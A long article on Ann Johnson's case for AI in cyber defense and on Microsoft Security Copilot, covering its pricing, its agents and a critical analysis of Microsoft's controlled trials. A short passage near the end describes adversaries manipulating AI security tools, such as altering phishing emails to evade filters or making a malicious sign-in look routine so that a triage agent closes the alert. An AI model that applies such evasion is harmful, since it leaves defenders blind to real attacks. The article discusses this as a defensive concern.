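# Ann Johnson on AI for cyber defense and Microsoft Security Copilot

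## What Security Copilot is and who presented it

Ann Johnson is a cybersecurity executive who joined Microsoft in 2015, rose to deputy chief information security officer, and left in May 2026 to run Mastercard's security business. Since at least 2019, she has argued that artificial intelligence can help defenders of computer systems keep up with attackers. Microsoft made the same case for Security Copilot, a generative AI assistant for security and IT staff that it announced in March 2023. Vasu Jakkal, another executive, was the product's public face rather than Johnson.

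### Johnson's posts

Johnson started in security in 2000 at RSA Security, where she built a business that checked identities for online banking and card payments, according to Rubin (2026) in *At the crossroads of AI, cybersecurity and commerce*, an interview for Mastercard's newsroom. One of her early titles at Microsoft was corporate vice president of the Cybersecurity Solutions Group. In that job, she oversaw how Microsoft took its security and compliance products to market, according to The Org's career profile, *Ann Johnson*. By 2020 she was corporate vice president for security, compliance and identity business development, a role that Chips Network's *Ann Johnson* summarizes as long-term investment and partnerships.

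In 2024 Johnson moved to the office of Microsoft's chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the security of the company's own systems. Black Hat's *Ann Johnson* (2024), a speaker biography for a conference that August, lists her as deputy CISO. She was responsible for all of the office's dealings with the outside world and for security risk management, standards and governance in Microsoft's sales and partner organization. Microsoft later listed her as deputy CISO for its Customer Security Management Office. At Mastercard she is executive vice president of Security Solutions, a job that covers fraud, identity and payment disputes as well as security, according to Mastercard's *Ann Johnson*.

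These jobs were mostly in strategy, partnerships and outreach. Johnson spoke about AI as a senior representative of Microsoft, which sells security products, and from 2024 also as one of the people responsible for Microsoft's own defenses.

### One alert in a security operations center

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of its work starts with alerts, which are automatic warnings that something looks wrong. In an invented but ordinary case, somebody signs in to a Denver payroll clerk's account at 3:10 a.m. from an internet address on another continent, forty minutes after the clerk's phone checked for mail at home. The company's identity software rates the sign-in as risky and raises an alert.

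The alert joins a queue in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, software that collects logs and alerts from many systems in one place. An analyst then has to decide whether the threat is real and how urgent it is, which SOC staff call triage. There are many possible harmless explanations, such as the clerk using a service that routes traffic through another country. The analyst checks whether whoever signed in passed a second identity check, such as a code sent to a phone, and whether the device has signed in before. The analyst also checks whether the account went on to open payroll files or set up a rule that forwards mail outside the company. The answers are in different logs, and getting them out often means writing a query in a specialized language, which in Microsoft's products is Kusto Query Language (KQL).

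If the answers point to an intruder, the analyst ends the session, resets the password and searches for the same foreign address in other accounts. Somebody then has to write a report for managers and the next shift. If the alert was false, the analyst's checks showed only that. A long run of false alerts causes alert fatigue, a loss of attention from handling too many of them. Microsoft (2023) named alert fatigue among the problems of security teams when it expanded Security Copilot that November.

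### The same alert with Security Copilot

Analysts can open Security Copilot as a standalone website or as a panel inside the Microsoft security product they are already using. Either way, they can start by asking a question in plain English. In Microsoft's examples from November 2023, staff could ask why a sign-in had required a second identity check or why a user's risk level had increased.

The software then turns the question into lookups. It gets sign-in history from Entra, Microsoft's identity product, and activity on the clerk's laptop and in the mailbox from Defender, which monitors devices and email. Logs from other systems come from Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. If a lookup needs KQL, Security Copilot writes the query. Microsoft listed that feature when it opened early access in October 2023, along with one-click incident summaries, response guidance, and explanations of suspicious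 scripts.

A large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to generate text, then writes up the results. For the clerk's account, the answer would give the time and place of the sign-in, the reasons for the risk rating and some suggested steps, such as a password reset. The analyst can ask follow-up questions and then have the software draft the report.

The analyst checks Security Copilot's output first. Microsoft conceded in its launch post that Security Copilot "doesn't always get everything right" and that AI-generated content can contain mistakes. In the payroll case, a mistake could be hard to spot. If the generated query covered the wrong hours, it would return no further activity, and the summary would look the same as one for an account the intruder had left alone. An analyst who wants to be sure has to open the query or the logs, which uses up some of the time saved.

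The 2023 version combined GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, with Microsoft's own security-specific model. According to the launch post, the Microsoft model receives the analyst's prompt and chooses the "skills" (ready-made routines for tasks such as hunting for threats) and queries that will get the most out of the language model. The post gives no size or test scores for the security model. It describes the model as "informed by" the 65 trillion signals that Microsoft collects each day, which could mean that the model was trained on the signals or only looks them up. Microsoft also said that the system keeps learning from users' feedback, but promised that customers' data would not train the underlying foundation models.

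### From announcement to late 2026

Microsoft announced Security Copilot on March 28, 2023, at an online event called Microsoft Secure. Early access opened in October to eligible customers who paid to take part. The product became generally available on April 1, 2024, as Copilot for Security, a name Microsoft used for part of that year. *Microsoft Copilot for Security is generally available on April 1 2024* (Jakkal, 2024) announced that by then the product could process prompts in eight languages and let customers save their own sequences of prompts for recurring tasks.

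The product changed more in March 2025, when Microsoft introduced AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Security VP Reveals Security Copilot's Agentic AI Transition* reported that six came from Microsoft and five from partner companies, with previews due in April. One of the six handles emails that employees have reported as phishing, meaning messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money. According to *Security Copilot for SOC* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, the agent classifies each report, closes the false alarms itself and passes only the malicious ones to a person. Unlike in the payroll example, where the analyst asked the question and judged the answer, the software makes the first judgment here, so a wrongly closed report may never reach an analyst. Customers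 have to set up the agents before they run.

In November 2025 Microsoft added a dozen more agents across its security products. The Defender blog post described one that hunts for threats through a plain-English conversation and another that writes new alerts to cover gaps in existing rules. A separate new optional feature records what an analyst does during an investigation and turns it into notes the analyst can edit before saving.

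In July 2026, Microsoft announced a second product, Perception, which drew much of the attention away from Security Copilot. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Latest Security Play*, reported that company officials described Security Copilot as a chat interface and "AI that assists", and Perception as "AI that acts". Perception has three teams of agents. Red agents look for ways in, blue agents triage and investigate alerts, and green agents coordinate repairs. Microsoft (2026) declared Perception generally available at its Ignite conference in November, with people still approving critical actions, and said its triage agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. That figure does not measure how many of the agent's verdicts were right. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, reported that four blue agents and the Recon Agent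 were generally available, while integrations and a feature for shielding vulnerabilities remained in preview.

Security Copilot remains on sale alongside it, and officials told Foley that the two would work together. The boundary is less clear than the slogans suggest, since Microsoft was still advertising "Security Copilot agents" on its pricing page in July 2026.

### What it costs

Microsoft charges for Security Copilot by computing capacity, measured in security compute units, not per user. Foley (2024) reported in *Microsoft Security Copilot to be available April 1 as a capacity-based service* that each unit cost $4 per hour at launch. Running one unit continuously for a year (8,760 hours) therefore cost $35,040, and running the three units Microsoft recommended starting with cost $105,120.

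Jakkal called this "pay-as-you-go", but customers paid for the capacity they reserved, whether or not they used it. In an example Microsoft later gave, a company reserves five units an hour, uses 3.5 units in total over two hours, and is billed for ten. At the launch price, that is $40. Customers could change the number of units at any time, but they had to guess how many they needed because Microsoft offered no simple conversion from units to questions asked. There was also no free trial, as chaitra_satish (2024) confirmed in *Microsoft Copilot for Security is now generally available* on Microsoft's product blog. In the comments on that post, one customer calculated the same cost of about $35,000 a year for a single unit, and another balked at committing about $3,000 without knowing whether the tool would suit the organization.

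A reserved unit still cost $4 an hour in July 2026, with a minimum of one unit. By then Microsoft also sold extra units for busy periods at $6 each, and charged for them only when they were used.

The price list now matters less for many large customers. Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) announced on November 18 that Microsoft 365 E5, a premium subscription that bundles office software with security tools, would include Security Copilot. Wes Miller, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, had told Foley in March 2024 that many customers expected this sort of feature to be built in. Customers get 400 units a month for every 1,000 user licenses, up to a maximum of 10,000 units at 25,000 licenses. At the $4 rate, 400 units would cost at least $1,600 a month. Only actual use draws down the included units, and unused ones expire at the end of the month.

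Existing Security Copilot customers with E5 got the benefit first, and Microsoft told other E5 customers to expect it between April 20 and June 30, 2026. By September, Nair's *Security Copilot Included In Microsoft 365 E5 And E7* (2026) described the product as part of both E5 and the newer E7 plan. Customers on these plans do not necessarily have it switched on. In October, according to Topedia Blog's *Security Copilot is not auto-provisioned for some Microsoft 365 E5/E7 customers* (2026), Microsoft withdrew a mistakenly published notice about automatic activation for some E5 and E7 customers. Organizations without a qualifying subscription still buy units by the hour.

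### The launch promises and their authors

Microsoft made three main promises in its March 2023 launch post. It promised that defenders would respond to incidents "within minutes instead of hours or days". It also said Security Copilot would "catch what others miss" by bringing up signs of an attack that might otherwise go unnoticed. Finally, Microsoft put the worldwide shortage of security staff at 3.4 million unfilled jobs and offered the product as a way for small teams to work like larger ones and for newcomers to learn on the job.

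Each promise needs a different kind of evidence. The first can be tested by timing the work. Testing the second requires knowing which attacks a team would have missed without the tool, which is much harder to establish. The staffing promise depends on whether less experienced people can correctly do work that used to need experts. By the time the product went on general sale, Microsoft had run two controlled trials comparing analysts using Security Copilot with analysts working without it.

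All three promises trace to Jakkal, then a corporate vice president for security at Microsoft. Jakkal's byline is on the March 2024 availability post, which repeats the promises that the product would help staff catch what others miss, move faster and build expertise. Jakkal almost certainly wrote the launch post too. Microsoft's press release on the launch, reproduced in KBI.Media's *With Security Copilot, Microsoft brings the power of AI to cyberdefense*, attributes to Jakkal the post's opening complaint that "the odds remain stacked against cybersecurity professionals" and most of the sentence that follows. IT Brief New Zealand quoted Jakkal on the skills shortage, and also quoted Charlie Bell, the executive vice president who headed Microsoft's security division. A year after the launch, Jakkal presented the product to reporters at a briefing in New York, which Crouse (2024) covered in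 *Microsoft’s Security Copilot Enters General Availability*. Neither the launch post nor the availability post names Johnson.

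## What Johnson has said about AI and defenders

Johnson was making the case for AI in cyber defense four years before Microsoft announced Security Copilot. Her main argument has hardly changed since. She says defenders have too many alerts and too few people, and that software can sort through the data so people can spend their time on the hard cases. But her estimate of how much of the work software can do has grown. In 2019, "AI" mostly meant machine learning that connected and ranked alerts. By 2025, she was talking about agents that could do nearly all of a SOC's work.

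### Azure Sentinel and the 90 percent figure

On February 28, 2019, Johnson introduced Azure Sentinel, the SIEM that Microsoft now calls Sentinel. In Microsoft's *Announcing new cloud-based technology to empower cyber defenders*, she wrote that many defenders spent their days chasing false alarms, and cited an estimate that the world would be short 3.5 million security professionals by 2021. She argued that cloud computing and AI could handle the volume of data that overwhelmed older SIEM tools, because cloud computing and AI were good at reasoning over huge numbers of signals and spotting anomalies.

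Johnson backed this with two results from early adopters. Threat hunting, the search for intruders who have not triggered an alert, had gone "from hours to seconds", and Microsoft had seen "an overall reduction of up to 90 percent in alert fatigue". She did not define alert fatigue or give the number of customers. The one customer she quoted, Corey McGarry of Tolko Industries, praised the clear view of the company's network but gave no figure for alerts.

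ITPro's *Microsoft launches cloud-native security management tool Azure Sentinel* reported the 90 percent claim but added that Johnson "neglected to mention how this was measured". The objection is fair, because a software company can count alerts more easily than it can measure how tired analysts feel. A team that gets 90 percent fewer alerts is probably less tired, but there is no reason to think it is 90 percent less tired.

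About a week later, Microsoft's *Reducing security alert fatigue using machine learning in Azure Sentinel* gave a partial explanation. It credited the result to Fusion, a feature that links alerts from different products, and described the result as a "median 90 percent reduction" found in measurements with outside customers and in internal evaluation. It again gave no sample size or definition. The wording had also changed from "up to 90 percent", which describes the best result, to "median 90 percent", which describes the middle one. Both can be true of the same measurements only if at least half of them were exactly 90 percent.

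A third version appeared in early 2020 in Microsoft's *Azure Sentinel uncovers the real threats hidden in billions of low fidelity signals*, which also explains how Fusion works. Fusion collects low- and medium-level alerts from a 30-day window and builds a graph that links users, machines and internet addresses by their activities. It then looks for chains of activity that resemble the stages of an attack, and ranks a chain completed within a day above one spread over several. A final round of scoring selects the few that people should see. For example, an office computer might connect to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the firewall might then detect odd behavior from the same address. Neither event would get much attention alone, but Fusion combines them into one serious incident.

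According to that post, Fusion reduced nearly 50 billion alerts in December 2019 to 110 clusters and then to 25 incidents. The post continues, "This is how Azure Sentinel reduces alert fatigue by 90 percent." A 90 percent cut would have left nearly 5 billion alerts, not 25, so the figure must come from some other comparison, which Microsoft did not describe. The alerts also came from thousands of customers, according to the post. If so, most of them had no Fusion incident that month, and their analysts presumably kept working through ordinary alerts.

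By February 2021 Microsoft had published a post on alert fatigue, *6 strategies to reduce cybersecurity alert fatigue in your SOC* (2021), which did not repeat the 90 percent figure. It cited research by the analyst firm ESG in which 44 percent of alerts went uninvestigated because of scarce staff and the number of security products. Johnson's diagnosis therefore had better support than the remedy. Early testers probably did see far fewer alerts, but the 90 percent figure cannot be used to measure fatigue or attacks caught.

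### What was left for people, 2019 and 2020

Johnson spent much of her March 2019 keynote at the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry event, on stress and hiring. Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC* reported her saying that AI and the cloud could cut detection time to milliseconds, but that "Technology alone won't solve our security problems". It also reported her saying that two-thirds of security and IT workers would take a pay cut to have less stress, and that stress leads to more mistakes.

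In an interview in Dublin, apparently in autumn 2019, Johnson told Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews* that an analyst who gets the same simple alert all day is like somebody who has to build the same Lego spaceship over and over. She said software should handle the repetitive alerts, partly because people are better at complex work and partly because they get bored. She also distinguished machine learning, which could recognize known malware, from a more capable AI that would judge whether something never seen before was safe. Most of Microsoft's work was still in machine learning, although the company was piloting AI in its own SOC to sort the queue.

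Johnson said AI or machine learning would not replace humans in a SOC "in my lifetime". She said she could teach a computer to do forensics, but not to follow an evidence trail or work out why somebody had broken in. She described much of security as "core police work" and said she hired former police officers for that reason.

In a post for Microsoft on February 20, 2020, about what she called "security AI", Johnson wrote that the company's products could identify and respond to threats 50 percent faster than a year before, and could automate 97 percent of the routine tasks that had taken up defenders' time two years earlier. She repeated the figures of 50 billion signals and 25 incidents, but described them as activity "within Microsoft", which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of customers in the company's other account. She ended by claiming that cloud technology and human expertise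 were giving "the advantage back to the defenders of cyberspace".

Part of the improvement was supposed to come from connecting products. Microsoft Threat Protection, which went on general sale that day, shared findings among the company's tools for email, identity, devices and cloud applications. Johnson told VentureBeat (2020) that those tools had already exchanged information, "but not automatically and at scale".

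The 97 percent figure covers only routine tasks as they stood in 2018, and it describes what the products could automate. Johnson did not say how much customers had actually automated, nor did she give a method for the 50 percent figure. In March 2023, Microsoft was still promising technology that would "tip the scales in favor of defenders". If software could handle 97 percent of routine work in 2020 and teams were still overwhelmed three years later, customers may not have switched the automation on, new routine work may have replaced the old, or routine work may never have been the main burden. Any of these would be a reason for caution about the still larger claim Johnson made in 2025.

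Six days after the 2020 post, she gave an RSA keynote called *Why Your People Are Still Your Best Cyber-Defense*. RSA Conference's abstract said that access to AI would decide whether organizations struggled or succeeded, and that attackers were turning to AI too. The talk was about building a culture in which people recover well from an attack. In her preview for Microsoft (2020), Johnson said that AI and machine learning would be vital tools, "but so will the human spirit".

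### Generative AI on Johnson's podcast, 2023 and 2024

The obvious source for Johnson's views after Security Copilot's launch is *Afternoon Cyber Tea*, the interview podcast she hosted and Microsoft produced. She usually asked the questions, so guests made most of the detailed claims.

In The CyberWire's August 2023 episode *Microsoft EVP Charlie Bell on the Future of Security*, Johnson called AI a coming "step change" for the industry, something she had "long believed", and asked Bell to cut through the hype and name uses that were already real. Bell argued that attackers choose where to strike but see only the part of a system they have reached, while defenders can see all of it but have lacked the means to use what they see. At the end, Johnson added that the industry had to close its staffing gap and that one way was "by automating everything". Neither of them mentioned Security Copilot,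 although Bell brought up GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers.

Johnson came closer to a thesis in The CyberWire's *AI* (October 2023). She had been saying for years, "even before GenAI", that AI would shift the advantage toward defenders and reduce the information asymmetry between them and attackers. A guest had just described that asymmetry. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws, said that defenders must know their whole system, while an attacker needs to find only one flaw. Johnson did not explain how AI would reduce the asymmetry. She added that machine learning had helped security for a decade or more and that the industry was still "in the infancy of the promise".

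Johnson appears to have made no prominent public statement about Security Copilot by name in 2023 or 2024. Promoting the product was Jakkal's job, so the lack of one does not mean that Johnson doubted it. Her author page on the official Microsoft blog lists only the Sentinel post of 2019 and the "security AI" post of 2020. The CyberWire's *Reflecting on 100 Episodes of Afternoon Cyber Tea* (2024) marked her podcast's hundredth episode in June 2024, less than three months after the product's general release. The episode replayed Bell's remarks on AI, but Johnson herself spoke about trust, community and tea. Her general optimism about AI should not be read as testimony that Security Copilot works.

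### The 2025 argument

Johnson set out her most complete argument in spring 2025 on *Screaming in the Cloud*, a podcast hosted by the cloud economist Corey Quinn. In Last Week in AWS's *The Latest on Microsoft Security with Ann Johnson* (2025), she started from her background in networks and data. She said security is "fundamentally a big data problem". An organization under attack probably already has the data that would reveal the attack, she said, but "you don't have visibility or you can't reason over that data fast enough".

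Johnson argued that AI can do that reasoning faster and that AI agents can then act on the results, "actually automating 90, 95% of what we do". This would free the smartest people for the hardest tasks. She believed that the technology "exists today" and that what remained was "an implementation and an architecture conversation".

She named no product, customer or measurement. "90, 95%" sounds like a round estimate made in conversation, so it would be unfair to treat it as a test result. It is still a much broader claim than the one from 2020, because the 97 percent referred to routine tasks, while "what we do" seems to cover everything a SOC does. Microsoft had only just announced the first Security Copilot agents when she spoke, so customers must have had little experience with them.

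In the same conversation, Johnson agreed with Quinn's complaint that companies "AI wash" their products, meaning that they put the AI label on whatever they already sell. She joked that every RSA Conference is "the year of" something. She also conceded that the industry was "lousy" at managing the identities of machines, devices and software services. She said AI could make a big difference there, but the work was "nascent" because everyone was rushing to fix the SOC first.

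Johnson was more guarded in two podcast episodes that summer. In June, she told a story in The CyberWire's *Security and Agentic AI* (2025) about a Microsoft expert who had written up a hard problem and its solution. A colleague replied with Copilot's answer instead, and the expert politely said it was "not entirely right". (Microsoft uses the Copilot name for many assistants, and Johnson did not specify which one.) Later in the episode, she described generative and agentic AI as "fairly nascent", a more cautious description than "exists today".

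In July her guest was Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president and chief product officer. Much of what Johnson said in The CyberWire's *Machine-Scale Defense and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) can be read as a list of what "implementation" would involve. An agent that hunts for threats has to work across products from Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike and every other vendor, or people will still have to piece the evidence together. Companies need common standards for giving agents identities and permissions, and for seeing and explaining what they do. Picking up a point of Patel's, Johnson also warned that AI security tools would never become mainstream unless their cost fell and their accuracy rose. If all this worked, humans would "become managers of agents", supervising software that handled cases for them, whereas in 2019 she had predicted that analysts would move from dull cases to interesting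 ones.

Her last notable remarks on the subject as a Microsoft executive were milder still. In March 2026, in The CyberWire's *Why Cybersecurity Fails Without Trust*, she said that AI had "certainly some good use cases", without repeating the 90 to 95 percent figure, and compared it with the early days of cloud computing, when governance and risk management lagged behind adoption.

### Where speed is not enough

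The weakest premise in the 2025 argument is that defenders already have the data. In the Denver payroll clerk's case, an AI system could read every sign-in record in seconds and still miss a stolen file if nobody had set the mailbox or laptop to keep the relevant logs. Johnson's wording is consistent with this, since lack of visibility and lack of speed are separate problems, and faster reasoning solves only the second. She also gave Quinn the best counterexamples: hospital devices, manufacturing lines, and oil rig equipment with a 25-year life. Their owners often cannot patch them and need to "get better signal" from them. The premise is probably sound for a modern office network with good logging but weak for a factory.

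The answers also have to be right, and the percentage of work automated doesn't measure that. Suppose a SOC gets 1,000 alerts in a day, and 10 are real attacks. A program that closed 950 alerts at random would automate 95 percent of the triage, but on average it would dismiss nine or ten of the real attacks. A good agent would dismiss far fewer, but readers can't tell the two apart without knowing how many of the closed alerts were real attacks. Johnson has not given that number for any of her claims since 2019.

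Automating 95 percent of a security team's tasks could save much less than 95 percent of its time, because the hard cases, which Johnson says stay with people, can take much longer. If 95 alerts take two minutes each and five take two hours each, the easy ones take 190 minutes in total and the hard ones take 600. Automating all 95 easy alerts would save about 24 percent of the team's time. That would be well worth having, but it would not close a staffing gap of millions.

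People also have to act on what the analysis finds. Johnson told Quinn that Microsoft had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time people working on its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide program to close security gaps, many left over from older systems. Much of that work is engineering and cleanup, which faster alert triage would not finish.

The attacker's speed also matters. In the August 2023 episode, Bell said intruders take about 77 minutes on average to reach their goal after getting in. A defender's margin is that time minus the time the alert waits, the time the investigation takes and the time the response takes. With invented but plausible delays of 30, 45 and 15 minutes, the defender finishes 13 minutes too late. If AI cuts the investigation to 10 minutes, the defender finishes 22 minutes early. But if attackers also use AI and need only 50 minutes, the defender is 5 minutes late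 again. Faster investigation should also shorten the queue of alerts, and if the wait falls to 5 minutes, the defender finishes 20 minutes early even against these faster attackers. Whether AI favors defenders therefore depends on which delays it shortens and how much time it saves attackers.

Johnson has acknowledged that attackers gain from AI. In the July 2025 episode, she suggested that defenders had no chance of achieving the industry's old aim of making attacks more expensive when attackers have AI, and asked how AI in defense might change that (the transcript attributes part of this passage to Patel). Patel pointed to better-designed products and smaller, specialized models that cost less to run. In February 2026 another guest, Dawn Song, discussed models that can find software flaws and write attacks but also help defenders automate repairs, according to the notes for The CyberWire's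 *Afternoon Cyber Tea with Ann Johnson 2.17.26* (2026).

Johnson's guests have offered better reasons than she has for why AI should help defenders more than attackers. Bell argued that defenders have more data. Yonatan Zunger, Microsoft's deputy CISO for AI, argued in the June 2025 episode that attackers have always been able to keep trying until somebody leaves a door open, while no defender could afford enough people to check every door all the time. Agents could make that constant checking affordable. Zunger's argument seems the stronger of the two, because agents would give defenders a new ability, while attackers would mostly get more of what they already had.

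It still depends on agents that intruders cannot easily fool. Hyrum Anderson, Siva Kumar's co-author and the other guest in October 2023, warned that an adversary can manipulate a model even at the task it does well, citing phishing emails altered to get past a filter. An agent that triages alerts could have the same weakness. If an intruder can make the 3:10 a.m. sign-in look routine, the agent may close the alert before any analyst sees it.

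## What the controlled trials measured

Between November 2023 and October 2025, Microsoft reported five randomized controlled trials of Security Copilot and its agents. In such trials, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a tool, which spreads skill and effort roughly evenly between the groups, so they can attribute a large enough difference in results to the tool. All five trials found that the tool helped overall, although some tasks took longer with it.

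### The trial behind the launch figures

The claims of "22% faster" and "7% more accurate" come from a trial that ran from December 2023 to January 2024, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024). The trial tested 147 professionals who did security work for Microsoft and other large companies through a staffing agency. Of these, 110 had at least five years' experience. Everyone worked in a copy of Microsoft Defender that contained two staged attacks. In one, ransomware spread across a network. In the other, a fraudster took over a mailbox, sent deceptive emails from it and deleted the copies. Half the participants also had Security Copilot.

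Three of the four tasks used multiple-choice questions, for up to five points each. The questions covered what the attacker's scripts did, what had happened in the incident and how to respond. The fourth task was to write a summary of the incident.

| Task | Score with Security Copilot | Score without | Change in score | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis (of 5) | 3.97 | 3.54 | +12% (p = 0.01) | 10.1% (p = 0.15) |
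| Incident report (of 5) | 3.13 | 3.15 | −1% (p = 0.88) | 20.5% (p = 0.01) |
| Guided response (of 5) | 2.97 | 2.95 | +1% (p = 0.17) | 26.3% slower (p < 0.01) |
| Incident summary (facts of 15) | 6.95 | 4.67 | +49% (p < 0.01) | 46.2% (p < 0.01) |
| Overall (score covers multiple choice only, of 15) | 9.74 | 9.07 | +7% (p = 0.04) | 23.1% (p < 0.01) |

The 7 percent is the 0.67-point gap between the overall scores divided by the 9.07 points that people scored without the tool. People answered about 65 percent of the questions correctly with the tool and about 60 percent without it.

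The p-value of 0.04 means that if Security Copilot had no effect on accuracy, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 4 of every 100 such trials. It does not mean there is a 4 percent chance that the tool is useless, nor does it measure whether 0.67 points matter in practice. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. This one is only just below that, so a repeat of the trial could easily produce a result that is not significant.

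Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from script analysis. The other two multiple-choice tasks showed differences of 0.02 points in opposite directions. The task scores sum to 10.07 and 9.64, a gap of 4.5 percent, but the overall scores differ by 7 percent. The white paper doesn't explain this discrepancy. It excluded people who scored worse than guessing, so each row may cover a slightly different group.

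For the written summaries, security experts listed 15 key facts, and a language model counted how many of them each summary contained. Even with Security Copilot, the average summary contained fewer than half. Participants could paste in Security Copilot's own summary, so the 49 percent gain partly reflects the difference between the software's draft and human writing. Edelman and colleagues disclose that they did not ask the grading model to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with seven correct facts and two invented ones would have got the same content score as one with only the seven correct facts.

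The time savings are adjusted for accuracy. Within the group without the tool, the researchers estimated how much longer people with higher scores took. They used this to predict how long that group would need to match the Security Copilot group's accuracy, then compared the prediction with the Security Copilot group's actual time. For example, if people without the tool average 40 minutes and 9 points, and each extra point goes with 4 extra minutes, they would need about 43 minutes to reach 9.7 points. If the other group took 33 minutes, the saving is 23 percent, compared with about 18 percent before the adjustment. The method is reasonable, but it assumes that people who took longer scored higher because of the extra time, when they may just have been more careful.

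The results in the white paper's text don't match those in its table. The overall time saving is 22 percent in the text but 23.1 percent in the table. The text also describes a 14 percent saving on script analysis as significant, while the table lists 10.1 percent, with a p-value too high for significance. A saving of about 22 percent would cut an hour-long investigation to 47 minutes, which is useful but far from the launch promise of "minutes instead of hours or days".

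Security Copilot made people slower at choosing a response, the step closest to stopping an attack. Edelman and colleagues attribute the delay to loading time, because the tool often took more than 20 seconds to open and this was by far the shortest task. That explanation is plausible, and faster software would fix the problem. *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, Microsoft's infographic about the trial, lists the three tasks that got faster but omits this one.

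Microsoft also advertised that 97 percent of these professionals wanted to use the tool next time. Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100, and any answer above 50 counted as agreement. The average answer was 90, so they did like it, but they had none of their usual tools in the trial and were comparing Security Copilot with Defender alone.

### Newcomers to security

Microsoft had first tested beginners, in October 2023: 149 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork who had ordinary IT skills and no security expertise. That November, Microsoft announced that those with Security Copilot were 44 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* (2023) took the figure in its headline from the questions about how to respond, and gave a gain of 11 percent for incident reports.

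By January 2024 the researchers had revised the reported accuracy gains down to 35 percent overall and 43 percent on response questions, and up to 25 percent on incident reports. They said they had changed their rules for cleaning the data and improved the grading of essays, and that the results were "qualitatively and directionally unchanged". The direction did stay the same, but essay grading can't affect multiple-choice scores, so the choice of which participants to exclude seems to have mattered a lot. Edelman's *Selected Copilot Experiments* (2024) still gave the old figure of 44 percent in May. South China Morning Post's *New Microsoft product uses cybersecurity AI to help companies track hackers* used the revised 35 percent, but described it as a result for "security workers" in general.

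Beginners with Security Copilot scored 9.67 out of 15, above the 9.07 that experienced professionals scored without it. This result is weaker support for Microsoft's promise that newcomers could do more of the work if the test doesn't measure expertise very well, and it probably doesn't, because beginners also did better than professionals on some measures when both groups had the tool or both lacked it. Without it, beginners included more key facts in their summaries, 5.9 against 4.7. With it, they scored higher on the response questions, 3.87 against 2.97. The professionals may have written more briefly, or trusted their own judgment over the software's suggestions. Because the two groups came from separate trials, we can't tell from random assignment which explanation is right.

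The beginners with Security Copilot estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only about 5 minutes longer. The difference was small partly because many people without the tool gave up and guessed, which is quick. The 26 percent saving therefore depends heavily on the adjustment for accuracy. The beginners' poor estimates are also a reason to be wary of customers' own estimates of the hours they save.

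### IT and identity administrators

A year later Microsoft ran trials with people who manage accounts and devices. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) analyzed results from 181 Upwork freelancers, about half of whom had less than a year's experience managing devices. Participants worked with simulated data from a small organization. They investigated failed sign-ins, explained the effects of device policies and worked out why devices did not comply with the rules. Microsoft paid those who finished in good faith between $70 and $130, depending on speed and accuracy.

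People with Security Copilot scored 6.97 out of 11, 35 percent higher than the 5.18 scored by people without it. After the adjustment for accuracy, they took about 44 minutes instead of 63, or 30 percent less time. More than half of the extra points came from three tasks with written answers, which a language model graded by counting key facts. On the four ordinary multiple-choice questions, the 12 percent gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, and people with the tool took 25 percent longer. Bono and Xu attributed the delay to slow loading and to people still learning the software. It was no longer significant when they excluded the first question.

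In one written task, similar to the case of the Denver payroll clerk, participants had to summarize a user's sign-ins on a particular day. Across the two written sign-in tasks, Security Copilot users earned 0.97 of 2 points, twice as many as the other participants, but still missed about half of the key facts. A quarter of the people without Security Copilot said they had used another AI tool, usually ChatGPT, which made the comparison fairly tough.

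*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, October 2025) reported a trial of an AI agent that suggests changes to sign-in rules, such as which users must pass a second identity check. The 162 participants were again freelancers, mostly with more than three years' experience. After the adjustment, those with the agent's suggestions were 48 percent more accurate and 43 percent faster than those without.

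The largest gain was in spotting which rules from a standard list were missing, where scores rose from 0.15 to 0.46 out of a perfect 1. Microsoft's *Delivering a Unified, AI-First Defense*, a 2025 marketing e-book, reported this as "up to 204% more accurate", which is correct but omits how low both scores were. The trial tested only the four tasks that Microsoft had designed the agent to perform. One group had software that proposed answers, and the other had to work them out. The results show that the suggestions were good enough to help, but not how much of an administrator's week they would cover.

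### The Phishing Triage Agent

The trial most relevant to a SOC tested the agent that sorts emails employees have reported as phishing. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, divided 167 outside security analysts into three groups to judge queues of 25 emails. The first group worked without the agent, on emails in random order. The second saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious first. The third saw the emails in the same order as the second, but nobody told these analysts that an AI had arranged them.

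The headline result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many true positives (correctly identified malicious emails) per minute. The analysts in the trial went through the whole queue, and Bono then calculated this figure as if they had seen only the emails the agent had flagged, as they would in the product.

Bono estimates that 83 percent of the improvement came from analysts having less harmless mail to read and 17 percent from the agent's verdicts and explanations. The study used 93 real emails reported by Microsoft employees, of which 11, or about 12 percent, were malicious. An analyst reading them in random order goes through eight or nine emails for each malicious one. If the agent flags exactly the right emails, the analyst reads only malicious ones. The gain is somewhat smaller than eight or nine to one because analysts with the agent spent 53 percent more time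 on each malicious email.

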